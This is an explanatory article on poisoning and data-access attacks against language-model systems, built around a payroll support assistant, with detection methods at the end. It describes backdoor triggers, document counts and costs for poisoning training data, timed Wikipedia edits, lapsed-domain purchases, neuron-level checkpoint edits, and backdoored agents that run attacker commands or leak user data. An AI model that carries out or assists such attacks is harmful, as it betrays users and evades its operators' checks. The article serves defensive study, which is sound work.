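# Poisoning and data-access attacks on AI systems: detection and containment

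## The data an AI system depends on and the two ways it is attacked

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data that an AI model learns from or retrieves, in order to change the model's behaviour. In a data-access attack, the attacker uses the model to get data they are not allowed to see. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, are open to both because text controls much of what programmers' rules control in other software. Training adjusts a model's parameters (its weights, often billions of numbers) until it predicts its training text well, and some of that text can be recovered afterwards. In use, the model takes in more text with each request, such as the user's question, documents that a search step fetches, and notes from earlier conversations. Instructions and data arrive through the same channel, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace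 many weaknesses of deployed models to this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a public taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2.

### One company's data, source by source

Suppose a company that sells payroll software wants an assistant for its support desk. It starts with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter. It fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset of several thousand past support tickets. It then connects the model to an index of internal documents, and some months later adds a memory and access to staff mailboxes.

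The model's developer pretrained it on a very large collection of web text before the company became involved, so anyone who publishes on the web could have written some of that text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that even attackers without their own website have a feasible route through public discussion interfaces, where strangers post on other people's pages. Vassilev and colleagues describe another route, in which a dataset is published as a list of web addresses and an attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. The company usually receives the model's weights and never sees the training text, but anyone who can query the finished model may recover passages through memorisation, the model's capacity to reproduce particular training text.

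Customers write much of the fine-tuning data, because a support ticket begins with a customer filling in a form. Support staff, perhaps including outside contractors, write the rest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that 250 planted documents were enough to open a backdoor, raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but adds that the practicality of this is less well studied. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats data from the stages after pretraining as usually private, curated and safe. That may be true for a laboratory that commissions its own examples, but not for a company that trains on its support tickets. Before training, only staff with access to the ticket archive can read the tickets. Afterwards, every customer who questions the assistant can in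 principle read them too, including the salaries and bank details in payroll tickets.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, often using a second model trained to predict their choices. The developer of the open-weight model has probably already done this with its own raters. If the company adds its own round and counts customers' thumbs-up clicks as preferences, every customer can also add to the training data, though each click has only a small effect. Raters can read the prompts and answers they compare, which may include other customers' questions.

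A document can affect the system's answers as soon as it is in the document index, without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's input. The search typically compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts are close together. Employees add to the index when they edit the company wiki, and outsiders add to it when an automatic process files their attachments there. People read from the index by asking the assistant questions, and someone has to build a permission check to ensure that they get only what they could have opened themselves.

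Memory consists of notes that the assistant keeps between sessions. The user can add to it, and so may any link or page that the assistant processes for the user. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The assistant reads its stored notes in later sessions, and any step that uses tools can also access them. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built tampered models that fetched stored user details and sent them to an outside server in over 94% of the requests designed to trigger this behavior.

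A mailbox is the easiest source to write to, since anyone who knows the address can send a message. The assistant reads the mailbox with the account holder's permissions, so a leak through a connected account can expose anything that person can access.

### Integrity and confidentiality

An attack on integrity changes what the system does. Poisoning is one such attack, and its most studied form is the backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only under a chosen condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a topic, a date or some other property of the input. Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text and clean data at every later stage. The largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts that contained an ordinary-looking trigger. On comparable prompts without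 a trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Their capability scores also matched those of an unpoisoned model, so a company testing such a model on everyday requests would not have noticed the backdoor.

Attacks on confidentiality reveal information to people who should not have it. In extraction, the attacker recovers training text by querying the model, as when a customer of the payroll firm gets the assistant to reproduce someone else's ticket. In membership inference, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data or in a retrieval collection. Even that can be damaging, because a rival who learns that a certain firm's ticket was in the set also learns that the firm is a client. Exfiltration moves data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, for instance when an assistant with web access sends a document's contents to an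 outside address.

An attacker can use poisoned data for either purpose. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 5,040 question-and-answer records and mixed in a small number from a simulated attacker who wanted the other contributors' questions. The attacker saw only the finished model's text output and did not know which base model the provider had used. His records read like ordinary contributions, but they trained the model to produce questions on a given subject, and this behavior extended from his own questions to other contributors' questions. For one 14-billion-parameter model tuned on mathematics problems, 50 poisoned records raised the share of other contributors' questions recovered nearly verbatim from 2.38% to 8.84%.

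This figure may not apply to other models or data. In another model trained on the same data, leakage rose only from 2.31% to 2.77%, even with twice as many poisoned records. In the variant closest to a support desk, where the attacker chats with a hosted assistant and the provider later trains on the logs, leakage from the 14-billion-parameter model reached 3.49%. The models were also trained on mathematics problems rather than payroll tickets. Still, the unpoisoned models leaked too, and how much a model leaks depends partly on whether the company chooses to train on the customers' words as well as the replies. When Furukawa and Oprea trained on replies alone, near-verbatim leakage fell, though poisoning still raised it in most configurations.

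The company's supplier could attempt the same thing by planting a backdoor in the model before releasing it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested this by having a simulated customer fine-tune a backdoored model on 5,000 private examples. By querying the fine-tuned model, they recovered up to 76.3% of the customer's queries in full. Furukawa and Oprea repeated the attack on their own mathematics and coding data and recovered between 0.22% and 4.52%, even with a looser standard of matching. These results differ too much for either to predict how much an attacker would recover from other data.

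### What counts as poisoning

Bad data, unlike poisoned data, has no attacker behind it. ITPro cites Amazon's face-recognition software, which in 2018 wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminals, as an example of bias from lopsided training data. The distinction matters to a defender because a filter that catches this year's carelessly mislabelled tickets will probably catch next year's, whereas a poisoner can study the filter and write tickets that get past it.

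An attacker who alters a model's weights directly leaves no bad record in the company's data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning. For the company, Zhang and colleagues' supplier attack is model poisoning, since every ticket in the company's training set was clean. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method by Wen and colleagues, in which the attacker adjusts a model's weights before release so that membership inference works better once a victim has fine-tuned it. Screening the tickets would not help against either attack.

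Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although it comes from someone with no right to instruct it. If a customer pastes such text into a chat window, the attack affects only that conversation and does not change the model.

A malicious document in the index is harder to classify. Suppose a customer attaches a file that looks like an internal policy note, and the filing process adds it to the index. If the note only states a false refund limit, the assistant repeats the false limit to everyone who asks about refunds. This is poisoning without injection, because the note contains no instruction. If the note also contains an instruction to include account details in answers, it is an injection as well, but one that can affect every user whose question retrieves the note, until someone deletes it.

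Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of a RAG collection as indirect prompt injection, which is injection by a third party through material the model reads. They do so because the attacker controls a resource that the model consults at run time, but not its training data. For a defender, it matters just as much that the poisoned document is stored. A stored file has an uploader and a date, and the same person may have uploaded others. That history is part of its provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. It therefore makes sense to treat the document as both poison and injection, by searching for it as one would for other poisoned data and limiting what it can make the assistant do.

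### Where NIST draws its lines, and what the attacker can see

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems it lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of resources the model reads, and query access. There are also four objectives. Availability attacks, which include poisoning that simply ruins a model, stop a system from being useful. Integrity attacks make the system serve the attacker's goals, and misuse attacks get around restrictions set by the system's owner. Security engineers call the fourth objective confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues call it privacy because researchers in the field already use that term. They list backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, which fits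 the leaking models above.

Flaws with no adversary behind them are out of scope, and so are ordinary cyberattacks on the platform around the model. For example, someone who uses a stolen password to get into the ticket database has not carried out a machine-learning attack in this sense, although that may well be the most direct way to get the tickets.

One of the taxonomy's distinctions has already become less clear. Vassilev and colleagues write that a backdoor attacker targeting a predictive system needs control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that occurs naturally on the target's own machines, so the victim supplies it instead. It worked far better than a rare string inserted into the input, which activated the backdoor in the largest model on only 10.5% of prompts.

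An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, a customer who finds out which open-weight model the company started from can download that model and practise attacks on it, though he lacks the fine-tuned version. Defenders' access varies in the same way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defences applied after training use white-box access and a small set of clean data. The payroll company has the weights and can use such defences. If it had rented a closed model over the internet, it would have about the same black-box access as its customers.

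### Counting successes and misses

Research on these attacks repeatedly uses four measures. The table calculates them for two experiments already described, Hu and colleagues' largest model with the natural trigger and the best of ten filter set-ups that Furukawa and Oprea tried against their own poison. Both teams published rates, so the counts are calculated from those rates, assuming 5,040 clean records.

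| Measure | Definition | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs | about 927 of 1,000 | 93% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of truly poisoned items that the detector flags | 38 of 98 | 39% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean items that the detector wrongly flags | 65 of 5,040 | 1.3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly poisoned | 38 of 103 | 37% |

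An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the command. They argue, fairly, that an attacker gets many tries and needs only one to work. But by this measure, a model that produced the command in just 8% of independent runs would also score 93%.

The filter's recall of 39% left 60 poisoned records in the training set. In the same study, 50 had been enough to more than triple the leak from one model, but the 60 left over may not work as well as 50 chosen by the attacker, so the comparison only suggests a risk. The filter's false positive rate was low, at 1.3%, yet nearly two of every three flagged records were clean because clean records far outnumbered poisoned ones. If the same 98 poisoned records were mixed into a million clean ones, the filter would flag roughly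 12,900 clean records to catch 38 poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.3%.

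## Where poison can enter training and how much it takes

Ways to poison a model before anyone uses it differ mostly in how much access they require. An attacker needs almost no access to publish a web page, but needs a supplier's access or a stolen account to alter a finished model's weights. The payroll company has to consider both, though the earliest attacks happen at the model's developer, where the company can do little except ask questions.

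### Web pages, lapsed domains and snapshots

A web page costs next to nothing to publish, but its author cannot know whether any developer will train on it, because developers collect only part of the web and discard much of what they collect. Anthropic considers getting pages into the training set the attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. If a developer kept one page in ten, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training set would have to publish about 2,500 where the developer's crawler would find them. The public discussion sections that Graf and colleagues studied may make this easier, because the attacker can write on established pages instead of waiting for a crawler to discover a new site.

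Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to poison training data without guesswork. One way was to buy lapsed domains that appear in image datasets published only as web addresses and captions. Anyone who later trained on the list would then download the attacker's pictures. They called this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different pictures.

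"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated the cost of controlling images in training datasets by buying the lapsed domains that had hosted them. The study looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and counted the images on lapsed domains that a registrar was offering for sale. For $60, an attacker in 2023 could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets. Older datasets had more images for sale because more of their domains had lapsed.

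These prices are out of date, and an attacker would have got somewhat less for the money than they suggest. Earlier research had shown that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset could be enough, but it assumed the attacker could change both the image and its caption, whereas someone who buys a domain controls only the image.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia, without spending any money. Many developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a snapshot. But Carlini and colleagues found that the official snapshot process visited articles in a fixed, publicly documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit the article just before. The snapshot would then keep the edit even after volunteers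 reverted it on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could have changed up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This would have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Nobody carried out these edits, and an attack anywhere near that size would surely have attracted attention. In 2023 the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset by any method.

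Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that need fairly few resources. The publisher of a list can guard against bought domains by including a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. However, the match also breaks if a website merely resizes a picture. The publisher of a snapshot can guard against timed edits by visiting pages in random order, or by holding the text back long enough for moderators to correct it.

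### How many documents a backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al.) tests whether a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to attack a model during pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker could poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Large models look fairly safe on that assumption, because poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

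The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after earlier work on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The training sets therefore ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. Into each set, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text to see whether clean data alone would dilute the attack. They tested all eight combinations of model size and data with each amount of poison, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

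The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, so random text scores very high. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

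At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share about 22 times larger, but the attack was no stronger. In Anthropic's published curves, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, ending at a rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, all four model sizes finished close together. The number of documents needed is therefore only roughly constant across model sizes, and 250 seems to be nearer the minimum for the small model than for the large ones.

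Souly and colleagues got similar results with a second backdoor. They taught a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language at about the same rate. Models needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them appeared in the same training batch. A model updates its weights once per batch, and the team suspects that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates, though they did not test this directly.

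The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are more relevant to the payroll company. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they tuned through OpenAI's public service. In both cases they shuffled the poison randomly among the clean examples, as most training software does by default.

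The figure of 250 is not a general safety threshold. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or ignore their safety training. The models that the team trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters and did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the team trained the Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

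### Later training, and results from 2026

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor from pretraining lasts through a complete training process. Their models learned to run an attacker's command on the user's machine, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish. After pretraining, the models went through three more stages on clean data: fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the attack success rate of the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The preference training used data meant to make the model safer, but in this experiment it had practically no effect on the backdoor.

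Just after pretraining, the success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which an assistant receives requests. The backdoor appeared once fine-tuning on clean data taught the model that format. A developer who tested the pretrained model and found no backdoor could still end up with a backdoored assistant.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poison: documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, and imitations of conversations in which an assistant obeys it. The prose documents worked better in most configurations, and searching web text for stray chat transcripts would miss them.

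Their results do not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters, though, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. A given dose of poison was therefore the same count and share at every model size. The attack's success rate rose with size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Larger models evidently learned or kept the backdoor better, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' view that size does not protect a model. But three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence of how the largest commercial systems would behave.

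Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens in their main experiment (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than Souly and colleagues used. In their lowest-dose run, Hu and colleagues cut this to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The largest model still ran the attacker's command at least some of the time. This evidence is limited, because one success in 32 attempts was again enough to count and the team trained each low-dose model only once. It does suggest that a model can begin to learn a harmful behaviour from roughly this much poison. However, the two studies are not independent, because Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both.

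The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not carry over reliably from one model to another. In Furukawa and Oprea's leakage experiments, twice the poison had far less effect on a second model. Souly and colleagues found that the number stayed roughly constant as the clean data grew, but their finding covers one behaviour in one family of models, and the same number may not hold for other behaviours or models.

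### Why a trigger depends on count and a general slant on share

It may seem odd that 20 times more clean text does so little to weaken an attack. A likely explanation is that almost none of that text has anything to do with the trigger. Suppose that *p* poisoned documents show the model what to do in some situation and *c* clean documents show it something else in the same situation. As a crude approximation, the model's tendency to follow the attacker is

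*p* / (*p* + *c*).

If the trigger is a phrase that nobody else writes, *c* is close to zero and the fraction is close to 1, however large the rest of the training set is. The attacker then only has to supply enough documents for the model to learn the association. This would explain why 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded regardless of the amount of clean text.

An attacker may instead want a more diffuse effect, such as making the model describe a certain payroll product slightly less favorably whenever it comes up. Ordinary documents about the product counteract this attack, so the attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. If the training set contains 10,000 ordinary documents about the product, 250 poisoned ones make up 2.4% of the documents on the subject. With ten times as much data, there would be 100,000 ordinary documents, and the attacker would need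 2,500 poisoned ones to keep the same share.

Real training does not follow this formula exactly, but Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment fits the explanation. For each poisoned example, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request that had no trigger. The rest of the clean data, which they increased to 100,000 examples, was harmless instructions that neither supported nor contradicted the attacker's rule, so it is not very surprising that adding more of them made little difference.

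Souly and colleagues tested only attacks that used triggers, so their results don't show whether a small fixed number of poisoned examples could also give a model a general slant. Phantom Transfer is a reason to doubt it, because that attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. Whatever the attacker is trying to change, whether a small fixed number is enough depends on how much clean text covers the same material as the poison. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. That attack targeted sentiment, but narrowly, because each phrase worked much like a trigger.

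A company should not set its tolerance for suspicious data as a percentage. A 1% limit allows 50 suspicious records in a set of 5,000 and 10,000 in a set of a million. Both sets pass, but the larger one gives an attacker 200 times as many chances to teach the model a trigger.

### Human feedback and contributed examples

To poison preference training, an attacker must be one of the raters whose choices are used in training. A malicious rater can prefer the harmful answer whenever a trigger appears in the request and judge honestly the rest of the time. The reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices, then learns to favor harmful answers only when the trigger appears, and may pass this behavior on to the assistant.

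Souly and colleagues cite two studies that show this is feasible. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data for a reward model in 2023. In 2024, Fu and colleagues published a broad set of tests that also covered direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Neither group examined how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and work on poisoning after pretraining has often reported only the poisoned share. The payroll company therefore cannot use these studies to determine how many bad ratings it could safely ignore.

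A company can at least consider who is able to submit the ratings it trains on. A hired rater usually judges requests that someone else wrote, so a malicious rater has to wait for one that contains the trigger. A customer who chats with the assistant writes the request and then rates the reply with a thumbs up or down. If the company trains on those ratings, one ordinary account controls both the trigger and the preference, and several accounts would add to the effect. The simplest protection is to use customer ratings to measure satisfaction and keep them out of training.

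Fine-tuning examples give an attacker more control because they contain the exact answer the model will learn. Many companies supplement their own data with open datasets that strangers can contribute to. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, from the software company ServiceNow, describes tests of three ways to compromise AI agents, models that can take actions as well as write text. One was to pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in the fine-tuning data. The paper suggests that an attacker could do this by contributing to an open dataset that developers trust.

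An attacker could poison the payroll company's own tickets in a similar way. A customer who wanted to plant 250 of them within a year would have to write about five a week, which would stand out from one account but probably not if spread across ten. But customers write only the questions, which limits their influence unless staff paste their wording into answers or the company trains the model on both questions and answers. An outside contractor who answers tickets can write the replies, and so poses a greater risk per ticket than any customer. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is for pretraining, so it doesn't show that fewer than 250 poisoned tickets would be harmless.

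### Downloaded checkpoints

An attacker who can change a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, doesn't need poisoned documents. Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable model into a backdoored agent. Neurons are the small computing units that make up a model, and many are rarely active in normal use. The technique, which Microsoft calls Lazarus, adapts a few of these idle neurons to recognise a trigger and force the model to write the attacker's command.

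TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test by Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. He changed ten neurons in an agent with 8 billion parameters and asked it to repair a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned an ordinary connection error, the agent issued a command to download and run an external script. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had discovered most of the technique on its own, so a lack of expertise may not stop attackers for long.

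Attackers do need permission to alter the file, which they could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The payroll company's fine-tuned copy is therefore as much a target as the model it downloaded. Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

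Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described attacks on coding agents through material that developers obtain after pretraining. The work was done jointly by Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. According to the summary, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which a victim's machine runs commands that an attacker has chosen. This supports treating both entry points as real risks, but the summary mentions no victims and is not evidence that criminals already use them. Microsoft's statement that it had seen no real attacks was about Lazarus, so it does not rule out real attacks that use poisoned datasets.

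To catch edited checkpoints, Microsoft recommends that companies compare each copy with the model it supposedly came from, both before first use and at each update. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for its further proposal to use AI agents as auditors. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who had designed around it. Comparison can show that someone altered a model after its release, but it would miss a backdoor that came from poisoned web text in the original developer's training data, because both copies would contain it.

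### The company's entry points

The payroll company can record all this in one table. The last column contains plausible entries for a company that has just started, and the payroll company would replace them with its own. The document index is not in the table because it isn't used in training.

| Entry point | Access needed | Amount needed, where someone has measured it | Present control |
|---|---|---|---|
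| Public web pages | Ability to post where a developer's crawler collects text | 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | None of its own; relies on the model's developer |
| Lapsed domains in a list of links | Money to buy the domains | $60 for 0.01% of either of two image datasets in 2023 (Carlini and colleagues); effect on a trained model not included | Uses no such dataset |
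| Timed edits before a snapshot | An ordinary editor's access and the snapshot schedule | Up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens within reach, by estimate; no money needed | None of its own; relies on the model's developer |
| Human feedback | A rater's job, or a customer account if clicks count as preferences | No reliable count | Stores clicks but does not train on them |
| Tickets and open fine-tuning datasets | A customer account, a contractor's login or a contributor's account | 50 records among about 5,000 more than tripled leakage from one model; 100 barely affected another (Furukawa and Oprea) | Logs the author and date of each ticket; nobody reviews tickets before training |
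| Downloaded or stored checkpoint | A supplier's position, or permission to alter the stored weights | About ten neurons (TechRadar) | Downloads from the developer's official page; makes no comparison afterwards |

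## Screening training data before it is used

To screen its support tickets before training, the payroll company would record where each one came from, hash its content so that later changes can be detected, remove duplicates, run filters, have people read a sample, and store the exact version used for training. The guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) covers most of these steps. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

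### Provenance, hashes and duplicates

For each ticket, the company needs to know which account submitted it, who answered it, when, and what software exported it. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping such records in a cryptographically signed ledger where entries can be added but not changed. Anyone who edits a record signs the new version, and the ledger stores it as a separate entry.

Provenance makes patterns visible that can't be seen in any single ticket, such as 40 questions about one obscure feature from accounts opened in the same week. It also lets the company remove every reply by a contractor whose login turns out to have been stolen. It can't show that a record is trustworthy, since an attacker with a valid login creates records whose provenance looks normal.

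If the company hashes its archive on Monday and the hashes still match on Friday, nobody has altered the tickets in between. But a ticket poisoned before it was hashed would also match, so it makes sense to hash each ticket as soon as staff close it. For downloaded data, the NSA and its partners recommend checking each file against the publisher's hash and discarding any that don't match. If the stored database fails its own certificate check when a training run begins, they advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

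Removing duplicates is recommended mainly because repeated text makes a model overfit, but it also limits an attacker who pastes one document 250 times. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes. Finding near-copies requires clustering or fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences. None of these methods would remove 250 separately written documents.

The company should count the copies before deleting them, because near-identical tickets from apparently unconnected customers are a warning sign. In data crawled from the web, repetition can also be reassuring. The NSA and its partners suggest that a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would have to poison many of them. Whether repetition is reassuring or suspicious depends on whether the sources are really independent, which is a question about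 provenance.

### Word counts and perplexity

The simplest filters look for words that don't belong. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used a word-frequency test that calculates, for each word *w*,

ratio(*w*) = frequency of *w* in the suspect data / (frequency of *w* in trusted data + a small constant).

The constant prevents division by zero when the trusted data lacks the word. The test removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold, which the team set to flag at most 5% of a clean dataset. The test caught every poisoned example in a known attack that relied on an invented word, and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the team's own clean data. It found nothing in another known attack, which used text about Israeli dishes.

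Other filters use perplexity, the measure of improbability that Souly and colleagues used to recognise gibberish. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes one called ONION, which deletes each word of a text in turn and recalculates the perplexity of the rest. If deleting a word makes the text much more predictable, somebody may have inserted that word as a trigger.

Filtering out high-perplexity (unpredictable) text works poorly on fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on poisoned examples hidden in training data promoted as improving benchmark scores. With the false positive rate capped at 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poison in one set and none of the poison that used a trigger based on meaning. The poisoned inputs were typically more predictable than the clean ones.

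The same study tested a filter based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts an answer. After two passes of training on the poisoned data, the filter selected the examples with the highest loss. The usual score for such a ranking is the probability that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores on three tasks were 0.029, 0 and 0. The ranking separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the poisoned examples had the lowest loss. A filter for unusually low loss would have worked very well here, but a defender doesn't know beforehand which end of the ranking to remove. Removing both ends would roughly double the amount of clean data discarded.

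Developers of large models already filter web text for quality, but this gives little protection against poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared published sets of poison with their clean counterparts and found that the shares passing the filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. In some comparisons, more of the poison passed. A perplexity filter removed slightly more of one poisoned set with a rare-word trigger, but published pipelines don't include that filter.

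The study also looked at Poison Fountain, a project by opponents of AI that offers corrupted text to web crawlers. A classifier used to build a large open pretraining dataset rated 42.6% of this text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. The classifier measures how polished text is, and the corrupted text is more polished than much of the ordinary web.

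### Looking for poison in a model's representations

A defender can also train a trial model on the suspect data and examine how it represents each example. This requires an extra training run, but it can expose poisoned examples whose text looks normal.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a poisoned classifier can arrive at the same label in two different ways. It recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it labels a stop sign as a speed limit because of a sticker that serves as the trigger. They recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes for each example just before choosing a label. They grouped these by label, reduced them to fewer dimensions and split each group into two clusters. In tests on digit images, traffic-sign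 images and film reviews, the poisoned examples almost always fell into a different cluster from the clean ones.

The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender has to decide whether either one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggested checking whether one cluster is much smaller, or whether two clusters fit the data better than one. Another check, which takes more compute, is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and see how the new model labels it. If the new model labels supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, they were probably poison. Poisoned and clean examples can fail to separate into different clusters when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

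Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example. For each label, their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and take its representation *R*(*xᵢ*), a list of numbers, for every example *xᵢ* with that label.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, *R̄*.
3. Find *v*, the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
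4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, *τᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected, and retrain from scratch.

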